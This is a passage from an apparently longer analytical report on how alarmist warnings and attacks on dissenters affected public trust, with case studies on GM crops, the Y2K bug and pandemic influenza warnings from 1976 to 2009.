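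Raids on trials also destroyed evidence that might have helped the campaigners. In British government trials published in 2003, fields of herbicide-tolerant GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields. These results supported the ecological objections much better than any study has supported the claims about health.

### Two studies of rats

In August 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that rats had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems after eating potatoes with an added snowdrop gene. He had not yet published the research. His employer, the Rowett Institute in Scotland, suspended him, barred him from speaking to reporters and did not renew his contract. The Royal Society reviewed his data and judged the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. The Lancet then published part of the work, despite objections from some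 of its reviewers.

The scientific criticism was sound, but the institute's treatment of Pusztai let campaigners present him as a man the authorities had silenced. In February 1999, a group of scientists from several countries publicly supported him, and the British press began to cover GM food intensively. Punishing him probably gave his claims more publicity than they would otherwise have received.

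Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist, published a more alarming study in September 2012. He and his colleagues gave rats GM maize, the weedkiller Roundup or both for two years. They reported more tumours and earlier deaths, and published photographs of rats with very large tumours. Reporters who wanted to see the paper early had to agree not to show it to other scientists, so the first articles contained little independent criticism.

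The study had 200 rats, but only 20, ten of each sex, were in the control group. Rats of this strain often develop tumours in old age, so differences between such small groups could easily arise by chance. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 because the results were inconclusive, though its editor found no evidence of fraud. Another journal republished it in 2014. Researchers funded by the European Union later ran a larger two-year study of the same maize and found no harm.

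By then the warning had already affected policy. Kenya's government banned GM food imports in November 2012, two months after the study appeared, and did not lift the ban until 2022.

The retraction didn't end the argument, partly because Monsanto had been involved behind the scenes. Documents from later lawsuits showed that its employees had encouraged scientists to write to the journal, and that the journal's editor had signed a consulting agreement with the company shortly before the study appeared. He denied that Monsanto had influenced the retraction. The study's faults were real regardless of who pointed them out, but people who already suspected the company now had a good reason to distrust the process.

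### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill children, especially where families eat little but rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version in 2000 and wanted poor farmers to have it without paying for a licence. This made it a difficult target for campaigners who said GM crops served only big companies.

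Greenpeace argued in 2001 that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. The first version did contain little beta-carotene, but by 2005 researchers had made one with up to 23 times as much. Greenpeace continued to oppose the rice, arguing that varied diets and vitamin supplements were better solutions. Potrykus was combative too, writing in Nature in 2010 that he held the regulation of genetic engineering responsible for the death and blindness of thousands of children and young mothers.

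Golden Rice's supporters also damaged their own credibility. In 2012, Greenpeace drew attention to a study in which researchers had fed the rice to Chinese schoolchildren without properly telling their parents that it was genetically modified. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 over ethical failings.

Protesters destroyed a trial of Golden Rice in the Philippines in 2013, but it is not clear that activists caused most of the delay. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover found little support for that claim in 2016. They pointed out that Golden Rice still needed more breeding work because it had yielded less than the local varieties farmers already grew.

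### The laureates' letter

In June 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed an open letter telling Greenpeace to abandon its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice. They wrote that opposition "based on emotion and dogma contradicted by data must be stopped", and asked how many poor people must die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking Golden Rice and that it had failed as a solution.

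The laureates were right about food safety. Their suggestion that Greenpeace was causing deaths was weaker, because Golden Rice was not ready for farmers. Few of the laureates were experts on agriculture or malnutrition, so their letter's authority came more from their fame than from their knowledge of the rice.

Greenpeace continued its campaign. Less than a month after the letter, the Philippine Supreme Court set aside its own ruling against field trials of Bt eggplant, in a case Greenpeace had helped bring. But according to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), the judges did so because the trials had already finished, and they declined to decide whether the crop was safe.

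Other supporters of the technology have called its opponents "anti-science". Before a European Parliament vote in 2024, dozens of laureates and over 1,000 other scientists urged its members to reject "anti-science fearmongering". That description is fair to someone who keeps citing the tumours Séralini reported without mentioning the criticism, but not to a farmer who worries about resistant weeds or the price of patented seed. Even some mistaken fears about health are not foolish. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), Lyons, Hasell and colleagues point out that people who know little about GM crops reasonably judge them by similar cases.

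### Do the strongest opponents know least?

*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 501 American adults, who said how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it. They then answered 15 true-or-false questions about science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Five were about genetics.

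People who opposed GM food more strongly thought they understood it better but scored worse on the quiz. For each extra point of opposition on a seven-point scale, people's rating of their own understanding rose by about 0.26 points out of 7, while their quiz score fell by 1.35 points on a scale from −45 to 45. The most extreme opponents would therefore score about eight points lower than people with no opposition, a modest difference on a 90-point scale.

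The researchers also surveyed 1,559 people in the United States, France and Germany. In all three countries, the gap between what people thought they knew and what they actually knew was wider among stronger opponents of genetically modified food. However, the link between stronger opposition and lower actual knowledge was statistically reliable only in the United States. The researchers found no reliable link between knowledge and rejecting the scientific consensus among 499 Americans asked about climate change, probably because people's politics mattered more.

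The quiz did not ask about patents or weeds, so it cannot show that opponents are wrong about those. But in a follow-up survey, 73% of opponents who gave a reason named food safety or health. The researchers suggest that people who overrate their knowledge are less open to new information, and may need to notice what they don't know before facts can persuade them. These surveys don't show whether campaigners caused the overconfidence.

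In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, published on the campaign website GMWatch, Robinson (2019) complained that the paper labelled opponents "ignorant extremists". That phrase is hers, but the paper's title is not much gentler. A title saying that stronger opponents are more confident but know less would have reported the same finding and given her less to object to.

### A campaigner who changed his mind

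Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped destroy GM crops in the 1990s. At a farming conference in Oxford in January 2013, he apologised and said he now supported the technology. While defending the scientific consensus on climate change, he had realised that he was rejecting the consensus on GM crops.

Lyons and colleagues used Lynas's speech to test whether a convert persuades people better than an ordinary advocate. In 2017, they showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos. In the first, Lynas only described the benefits of GM crops. In the second, he listed his old beliefs as "myths" and corrected them. In the third, which was more than twice as long, he also explained how he had changed his mind and described the movement he had left as anti-science.

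Both versions of the conversion story made Lynas's arguments seem stronger, by 0.28 points out of 7, but did not make him seem significantly more credible. People who found the arguments stronger also viewed GM food more favourably, so the researchers conclude that the story worked through its arguments rather than through admiration for him for admitting a mistake. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?* quotes Lyons as "more optimistic" about changing minds on issues that are not dominated by ideology.

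The effect on attitudes was probably small. The paths in the researchers' statistical model add up to an advantage over plain advocacy of only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers also measured attitudes before they asked about the arguments, so some people may have called the arguments strong because they already liked GM food. And 54% of those who saw the plain video thought that Lynas had changed his mind, which made the comparison less clear.

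The longest video did no better than the short conversion story, so accusing the movement of being anti-science brought no visible benefit, even when a former member did it. However, this video also contained other material. Only 18.6% of participants considered genetic modification very or extremely important, so the experiment is weak evidence about committed opponents. Its results are consistent with Yuan's experiments, in which insulting GM skeptics made a writer less likable and his argument weaker. Lynas criticised his own former beliefs, which is a way to call a claim false without insulting the listener.

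### Why Europe and the United States diverged

The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. Today European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. GM varieties make up more than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton planted in the United States.

Combative advocacy alone cannot explain this difference, because Americans heard much the same campaign. An American invented the word "Frankenfood", and most Americans in the Pew survey also doubted that GM food was safe. But American regulators decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special approval, and farmers had planted millions of hectares of GM crops before many shoppers had heard of them. When Californians voted on compulsory labels for GM food in 2012, food and seed companies spent about $46 million opposing the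 measure, and it narrowly failed.

European campaigners were also lucky with their timing. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans arrived that autumn, when many Europeans had just learned not to trust official statements about food. The new crops offered benefits to farmers but hardly any to shoppers. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost, just as Americans could give up spray cans. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, which would be expensive to replace.

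### What the law says now

In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that crops made with newer methods such as gene editing must follow the same rules as older GM crops. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti write in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that complying with these rules often costs several tens of millions of euros, which effectively limits the market to large multinational companies. Campaigners who feared corporate power therefore helped to bring about rules that favour the biggest corporations.

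On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted a law that loosens the rules for plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, while cisgenesis adds genes from plants it could breed with. The European Commission says the law will apply from 17 July 2028. Plants with only a few changes of a kind that ordinary breeding could have produced will be exempt from the GM rules once regulators verify that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

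Critics complained that the Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders", according to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). But they did not lose everything. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at the Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot get the exemption. Environmental groups fought these kinds of crop hardest in the 1990s. Crops with genes from unrelated species also remain under the old rules.

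Philippine regulators approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in July 2021. Greenpeace, the farmers' network Masipag and others petitioned against it the following year, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered a halt to work on Bt eggplant. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects. No crop could meet that standard, and Diethelm and McKee include demanding the impossible among the techniques they associate with denialism. However, a court that applies a precautionary law is not necessarily acting in bad faith.

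PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice locally, appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025. The ruling has not ended GM farming in the country. Manila Bulletin reports that farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of GM maize. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026.

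ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, reported on a two-day event it had organised for Philippine judges with CropLife Philippines, an industry group. Representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals attended, and the programme included a visit to a seed plant. Judges may well need to learn about biotechnology, but teaching them with the industry invites the suspicion of corporate influence that opponents have encouraged for 30 years.

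### Whose trust mattered

Nobody seems to have measured trust in Greenpeace before and after its GM campaign. It most clearly lost credibility among scientists, as the laureates' letter shows, and among environmentalists such as Lynas, who thought it inconsistent to defend the scientific consensus on climate while rejecting it on GM food. Greenpeace may therefore have lost useful allies on climate change, though that is hard to prove.

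In Eurobarometer surveys during the 1990s, Europeans trusted environmental groups to tell the truth about biotechnology much more than they trusted industry. Supermarkets had to please them and ministers needed their votes, so Greenpeace could do without molecular biologists' approval. A group that tells people to avoid a food also has an easier task than one that asks them to accept it, because an unsure shopper can buy something else.

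The 2026 law doesn't necessarily mean that this advantage has faded, because lawmakers had other reasons to change the rules. Gene editing often leaves no foreign DNA in the plant, and supporters promised crops that could withstand drought and need fewer pesticides. Jessica Polfjärd, who led the Parliament's work on the law, called the vote a "historic victory" for farmers and talked about competitiveness and food security.

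## What happened to the Y2K warners' credibility when little went wrong?

In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers could fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on this "Y2K" (year 2000) bug, and the day passed with few serious failures. The fault was real, and repairs prevented serious trouble in large systems, but many people decided afterward that the danger had been a hoax. The most frightening predictions were wrong, and some of the money was probably wasted. The best-known warner faced ridicule, and skeptics who had predicted few problems got little credit.

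### How two missing digits could stop a computer

A program can work out someone's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. Bowen (2015), a blogger born in 1970, uses himself as an example. In 1995, the calculation was 95 − 70 = 25. In 2000, it would be 00 − 70 = −70, and the program would either stop or give his age as −70.

Interest calculations could go wrong in the same way. If a customer deposits $1,000 at the start of 1999 at 5% simple interest, the bank should add $50 after a year. But a program that stores years as two digits calculates that 00 − 99 = −99 years have passed, so the interest is $1,000 × 0.05 × (−99) = −$4,950, and the customer appears to owe the bank money.

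Errors caused by two-digit years appeared well before 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American woman who was invited to join a class for four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88". Programmers had left out the century when storage was expensive, and few expected their programs to last so long.

Each correction was simple, but finding all the dates was hard. A bank might have more than 50,000 programs, many of which passed dates to one another. Machines such as lifts and power station controls also contained billions of "embedded" chips, and at first nobody knew how many depended on the date.

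### From "Doomsday 2000" to stockpiled food

Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, told his boss about the Y2K problem in 1978. His boss told him to relax because somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. In 1993, the magazine Computerworld published his article on the subject and titled it "Doomsday 2000", as he recalls in an oral history by Columbia Engineering. He wrote of his own profession, "What we have delivered is a catastrophe".

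De Jager (1997), in *You've got to be Kidding!*, asked readers to imagine a world with no air traffic or traffic lights, in which business "would come to a halt". He emphasized the worst case, but he began with the condition "Unless they are fixed". He said he wanted people to test their own systems, and invited them to "rip me to shreds" in print if the tests proved him wrong.

Others were gloomier. Ed Yourdon, a respected American writer on software engineering, and his daughter Jennifer published *Time Bomb 2000*, which told families how to prepare for disruptions lasting from a few days to ten years. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, expected the bug to bring down industrial society. LA Weekly recommended North's website for its many links, even to readers who did not share his pessimism.

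John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, was much calmer. In *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998), he told reporters that serious problems were not inevitable and that nobody had enough hard data to predict the outcome. He called the bug a management challenge because the repair was "relatively straightforward". In November 1999, he told Congress that the country's basic infrastructure was ready but that "not every system will be fixed", according to the Office of International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

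Koskinen took the fault seriously. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he said that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". He disagreed with the doomsayers about whether people could repair enough systems in time.

### Who attacked whom

De Jager received more abuse than he gave. Governments, industry and the media dismissed him as "a crank, fanatic, doomsday prophet and crook", according to The Irish Times' *Defying the bug at 32,000 feet*. When he later announced that banks and telephone and power companies were in good shape, people who still expected a collapse criticised him for changing his mind. He saved his sharpest words for these critics, replying, according to Chalmers, that good news "spoils the fun" of those trying to incite panics and runs on the bank.

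Skeptics were called "Pollyannas", after the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a children's novel. One of them, the Australian economist John Quiggin, wrote a newspaper article in December 1999 headlined "Panic merchants owe us a bottle". Neither insult was very serious. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that blame did more than name-calling to keep skeptics quiet. A manager who proposed waiting to see what broke might save the company some money, but would be blamed for any failure and might expose the company to a lawsuit, whereas overspending carried almost no risk for a manager because a quiet New Year would look like success.

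Quiggin also thinks writers like North put skeptics at a disadvantage. Few policymakers took North seriously, but his presence let supporters of a huge repair programme see themselves as the sensible centre and dismiss skeptics as the opposite extreme. This resembles a positive radical flank effect, although Quiggin did not measure it.

### Did alarm drive the repairs?

Some of the largest organisations started work before most people had heard of the problem. Koskinen said that the Social Security Administration, which makes long-range financial forecasts, began in 1989 after finding that its systems could not handle dates after 1999. The New York Stock Exchange had finished by the end of 1996, after seven years of work. Both projects began before de Jager's 1993 article, so it cannot have prompted them.

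Elsewhere, technical staff often knew about the fault when their bosses did not. Thomas cites a British survey of 535 organisations from May 1995, in which 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were. Only 8% of the organisations had done a full audit. Articles and speeches by de Jager and others probably helped to close this gap.

Executives then came under pressure from auditors and the threat of fines, which were harder to ignore than a frightening essay. By 1997, most audit firms had told clients to get their critical systems certified, or the firms might not be able to approve their accounts. Visa prepared to fine banks whose card machines rejected cards that expired in 2000.

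De Jager doubts that fear was decisive. He told Columbia Engineering that companies spent billions because they tested their systems, hoping to prove him an idiot, and found that he was right, not because he had written "a really scary essay". But Rob England, who promoted Y2K work for a software vendor, thinks organisations "needed panicking", because nobody did much until the last couple of years. Both accounts could be true of different organisations. Alarm was probably most useful for getting the attention of senior managers and late starters, while tests and audits determined how much work the large organisations did.

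### The case that the repairs worked

The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Koskinen put the worldwide cost at around $200 billion, and other estimates reached $500 billion or more.

Engineers found alarming faults by setting clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system let no one in or out. The operators of a Swedish nuclear plant tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. The British Ministry of Defence discovered that the bug would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its systems would have failed.

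Engineers also missed some faults. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists hundreds of reported problems, including a one-day delay in $50 million of American Medicare payments. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that its computer listed as 100 years overdue. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a mistake in one of its own repairs.

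The most serious known failure was in Britain. A computer system used by nine hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some who were at high risk learned too late that they should have had further tests. Thomas reports that no one discovered the problem until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies born with the condition.

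The Senate Special Committee concluded that the effort had been justified, but its members had spent two years promoting it, and Thomas had led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte. The faults that engineers found in tests are still good evidence, whoever reports them.

### The case that much of it was wasted

Quiggin accepts that repairs prevented some problems, but thinks most of the money was wasted. His best example is Italy, where the government's Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999. Later that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Yet Italy had no serious disruption, and neither did millions of small firms that had done little or nothing.

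Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in time. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed by late 1999, so by that ratio none would fail in 2000. He therefore recommended repairing the few systems that had to run continuously and using "fix on failure" for the rest, which means correcting faults only after they appear.

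### What divides the two readings

If the warnings were right, countries that made few repairs should have suffered more, so comparing countries is the best test available. But Italy did make repairs, so comparing it with the United States only compares a smaller effort with a larger one. Thomas cites figures showing that in 1999 Italians spent $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, while Americans spent about $195 per line. The number of lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had. The full gap in spending was probably wider, because Americans had started earlier.

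Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Koskinen gives the example of lifts, which engineers tested for about a year before concluding they were safe. A country that started in 1999 could skip that year. Software companies had issued corrections by then, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or more to a few cents. Quiggin replies that if starting late was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. That might have worked for Australia, but it could not have worked for every country, because some had to do the work first.

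A lack of official reports is weak evidence that nothing broke. The Senate Special Committee noted that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Companies had even less reason to report failures, since a bank that admitted it could not move money might start a run on its deposits. Italy also had problems, including a court system in Bari that erased its data for 1999.

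The experience of small firms supports Quiggin better. In surveys, over 70% of American companies said they had had Y2K glitches before the new year, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Fix on failure evidently worked for many ordinary problems, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure, as they would if a cash register stopped. The hospital computers kept producing wrong test results that looked believable.

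The warnings about embedded chips were badly mistaken. In late 1998, experts expected 2–3% of the chips to fail. A year later, tests suggested that only 0.001% would. Much of the fear about lifts, power stations and household appliances was based on the earlier figure. But programmers found many real faults in large financial and government systems, and banks with millions of lines of code could not have repaired them in a weekend.

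Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research company IDC had estimated the worldwide cost of hype at $70 billion. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, rejected the figure because it relied on comparisons with less computerised countries such as Russia and Vietnam. Even if IDC was right, $70 billion was about a fifth of the $320 billion it thought the world had spent. Quiggin's "most" is therefore hard to establish. He complains with good reason that no government carried out a serious evaluation, since the official Australian report on a programme costing an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long.

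### The prevention paradox

"The irony", Koskinen said, was that because people had worked so consistently on the problem, others now doubted that it had been a big one. This is the prevention paradox as the term is used here. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined it for something else, the fact that a health measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part.)

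In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur tells a parable about the Y2K warners. A German town hears that the year 1000 will bring rats and hires expensive rat preventers. No rats come, and the embarrassed city fathers demand to know what they paid for.

A quiet New Year is expected if the danger was real and the repairs worked, but also if there was never any danger. Where repairs were thorough, it should therefore not change anyone's mind much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is, thorough repairs give a 90% chance of a quiet night, and if it isn't, a quiet night is certain. After a quiet night, that person should lower their estimate only to about 47%. In a country that has repaired very little, the chance of a quiet night if the danger is real might be just 20%. A quiet night there should lower the estimate from 50% to about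 17%, which is why the dispute over Italy matters so much.

The paradox can also protect people who were wrong. Arthur's rat preventers could claim success whether or not any rats had been coming, and Quiggin points out that supporters of Y2K spending could do the same. Anyone who claims that their work prevented trouble needs further evidence, such as faults found in tests or problems in places that made no repairs.

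Nobody seems to have measured public trust in computer experts before and after Y2K, so the effect on their credibility is uncertain. De Jager says people called the warners "fear mongers, charlatans, and scam artists". Koskinen did better, winning praise from the Senate Special Committee and later running the Internal Revenue Service. His calmer message may have helped, but he also had an official position and a long record as a manager. Skeptics did not gain much either. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* described the result for skeptics like him as "vindication, but no credit".

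The damage may have spread to other subjects. Thomas says people now cite Y2K to argue that expert warnings, such as those about climate change, should be ignored. He thinks this is completely the wrong lesson.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Critics who accuse someone of crying wolf, as some now accuse people who warn about AI, assume that a false alarm reduces trust in later warnings. The best evidence on this comes from weather forecasts, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns whether they were right.

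In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computerised adviser recommended when to salt, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting unnecessarily.

People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but also when they were very rare, possibly because an adviser who almost never gives a false alarm must wait to warn until a freeze is nearly certain, and so will miss some freezing nights. Making false alarms slightly less common had no significant effect. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

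Evidence from real tornadoes is more worrying. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes were expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. They adjusted for other differences between tornadoes and places but did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, so something else about areas with many false alarms could explain part of the difference.

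Forecasts of global catastrophe are harder to study. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. The researchers argue that failed predictions harm the credibility of climate science, but they did not measure public trust. The record they collected was also bound to look poor, because nobody would have been compiling it if one of the more apocalyptic predictions had come true.

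Y2K differed from the road-salting experiment because it happened only once, and most people could not tell whether it had been a false alarm. A cry-wolf effect is therefore plausible, but the weather research cannot show how large it was.

### What protects a warner

LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that warners should state a probability. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, also found that people consistently made better decisions when forecasts included uncertainty estimates. Unlike a flat prediction of disaster, a forecast of a 10% chance is not proved wrong if the disaster doesn't happen. Nobody could have calculated a precise probability for Y2K, but warners could have given a rough range and explained what it depended on. Sagan's Kuwait forecast would have been easier to defend if he had done the same on television.

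Stating a warning's conditions matters too, especially when people can prevent the harm. "Business will halt unless companies repair their software" remains true if companies repair it and business continues. De Jager stated this condition in 1997, but a title like "Doomsday 2000" leaves it out. Journalists may also have little interest in conditions. De Jager told IT World Canada that the BBC would send a camera crew to interview him at Heathrow only if he was going to say things were wrong.

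A date makes a warning easier to act on and to test. De Jager thinks his task was simpler than Greta Thunberg's climate campaign because his problem had a deadline. But a date also exposes careless predictions. In a message reproduced in *How Y2K doomsayers got it wrong* (Anonymous, 1999), the journalist Declan McCullagh recalled predictions that people would be fleeing the cities by early 1999 and that house prices would plummet. Warners who predict trouble before the main deadline should say in advance what they will conclude if nothing happens. Quiggin found that people still believed Y2K was just as serious after feared dates in 1999 passed quietly.

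The best answer to the prevention paradox is a record of each fault people fixed, how engineers found it and what it would have done. Congress encouraged companies to share information by limiting their legal liability, but they still had reason to fear embarrassment and the loss of customers. The Senate Special Committee could not verify every incident on its list or confirm that Y2K had caused each one. Governments could also have tested Quiggin's argument with little harm by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counting how many failed.

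Correcting a warning as the evidence improves is honest, but it may not protect the warner's credibility. According to Saint Aardvark's *Peter de Jager*, de Jager took the criticism after 2000 hard and pointed out that he had written in 1998 that the problem was effectively solved. He also spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London to show that he thought flying was safe, but many people still remembered him for "Doomsday 2000".

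## Did alarm and attacks on dissenters damage pandemic warnings?

False alarms about influenza ended some officials' careers and, in France, probably made people less willing to get vaccinated. During COVID-19, some leading scientists attacked colleagues who disagreed with them. Americans' trust in scientists fell in those years, mainly among Republicans, but the fall had many other causes, and it is unclear how much the attacks contributed.

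### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that experts then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the Center for Disease Control (CDC), where they helped run the campaign, had compared the danger to the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. An official in the health secretary's office, not the CDC, invoked the 1918 pandemic in a memo to the White House. One scientific adviser wanted to stockpile the vaccine rather than give it to people immediately.

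The pandemic never came. About 45 million people got the vaccine in ten weeks, and doctors then noticed more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Officials halted the campaign in December. Two months later, a new health secretary dismissed David Sencer, the CDC's director.

That secretary also commissioned a study of what had gone wrong, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), in which Neustadt and Fineberg blamed, among other things, specialists' overconfidence in "theories spun from meagre evidence". They did not describe a campaign against skeptics, so this case is an example of emphasizing the worst case rather than of combative advocacy.

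Historians have claimed, according to UPI (2009), that the affair caused a lasting backlash against mass vaccination, but the evidence is thin. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and perhaps even positive, since it may have introduced millions of people to flu shots, but they cautioned that "nobody has good information". In a 1985 poll described by Marist Poll, only 3% of Americans listed vaccine safety among their top three health risks, though a question about top risks would miss milder doubts. The affair clearly hurt the officials and their advisers. Neustadt and Fineberg found that "cheeks flush, brows furrow, voices crack" when these people discussed it more than a year later.

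### Bird flu in 2005

On 29 September 2005, the United Nations appointed David Nabarro, a British doctor, to coordinate its work on bird flu. He told reporters that day that he was "almost certain" there would soon be a pandemic, and that it could kill between 5 million and 150 million people (CIDRAP News, 2005).

The World Health Organization (WHO), where Nabarro had worked, distanced itself from his top figure of 150 million deaths the next day and estimated 2 million to 7.4 million, according to The Irish Times' *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m*. A spokesman called 7.4 million "the most reasoned position" but did not say that 150 million was wrong, The Independent reported. Nabarro had given a range and said the death toll would depend on how the world responded, but many news reports quoted only the highest number.

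The virus had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Nobody could know how deadly a strain that spread easily would be, so both estimates were largely guesswork.

When the next pandemic began in 2009, 74% of countries had a plan, largely because of bird flu. But they had planned for a much deadlier disease than the one that arrived.

### "Faked pandemics"

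WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, another swine flu, in June 2009. Most cases turned out to be mild. In December, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together national politicians from 47 countries.

The resulting report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), was more careful than the motion but still severe. Flynn wrote that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger, that governments had wasted large sums and that secrecy had raised concerns about the influence of drug companies. He feared that people would ignore advice about the next pandemic, which might be worse. Bonneux argued in the British Medical Journal, in *Preventing iatrogenic pandemics of panic*, that doctors had largely created the scares over both bird flu and swine flu.

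WHO then asked a committee of outside experts to review its work. Its chairman was Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 affair. In 2011, the committee reported that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the decision to declare a pandemic. It thought critics should judge WHO by what people knew at the time. In one early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died.

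The committee nevertheless thought some of the suspicion was WHO's own fault. WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret for over a year, and several of them had declared potential conflicts of interest. One of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on how far a disease had spread. WHO changed the page without explanation, and so appeared to have altered the definition to fit a mild disease.

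The committee found that WHO had been too slow to admit that some criticism was legitimate and too weak in answering attacks on its integrity. It recommended that WHO acknowledge its mistakes and respond vigorously to unwarranted criticism. An organisation's response to unwarranted criticism is more convincing when it also admits its mistakes.

### Did the false alarms weaken preparedness?

*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 602 Swiss people in spring 2009 and again a year later. Their trust in seven of the eight institutions fell, with the largest drops for WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations. The survey cannot show whether people were reacting to the alarm, the accusations against WHO or worries about the vaccine.

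The best evidence of lasting harm comes from France, where only about 8% of the population got the H1N1 vaccine. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) used pharmacy records, which are more reliable than people's memories. Seasonal flu vaccination had been rising before the pandemic. In the season after it, vaccination fell by 12% to 25% in almost all at-risk groups, to below its earlier level, and it had not generally recovered by 2016.

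Verger and colleagues describe this as a prolonged crisis of confidence that began with the 2009 campaign. But people may have objected to the campaign's cost or secrecy, or to the safety of the vaccine, as well as to the alarm. In Finland, the vaccine's side effects were an important source of distrust for many parents interviewed for *Why do parents refuse childhood vaccination?*. An exaggerated warning did not cause those side effects, though it may have led more people to take the vaccine.

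French politicians may also have learned to prepare too little for pandemics. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister in 2009, ordered enough vaccine for 42 million people, and critics accused her of wasting €1 billion. She later said that after what happened to her, politicians thought "it was riskier to do too much than too little", according to The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic*. The state's stock of face masks fell from 2.2 billion in 2009 to 117 million when COVID-19 arrived.

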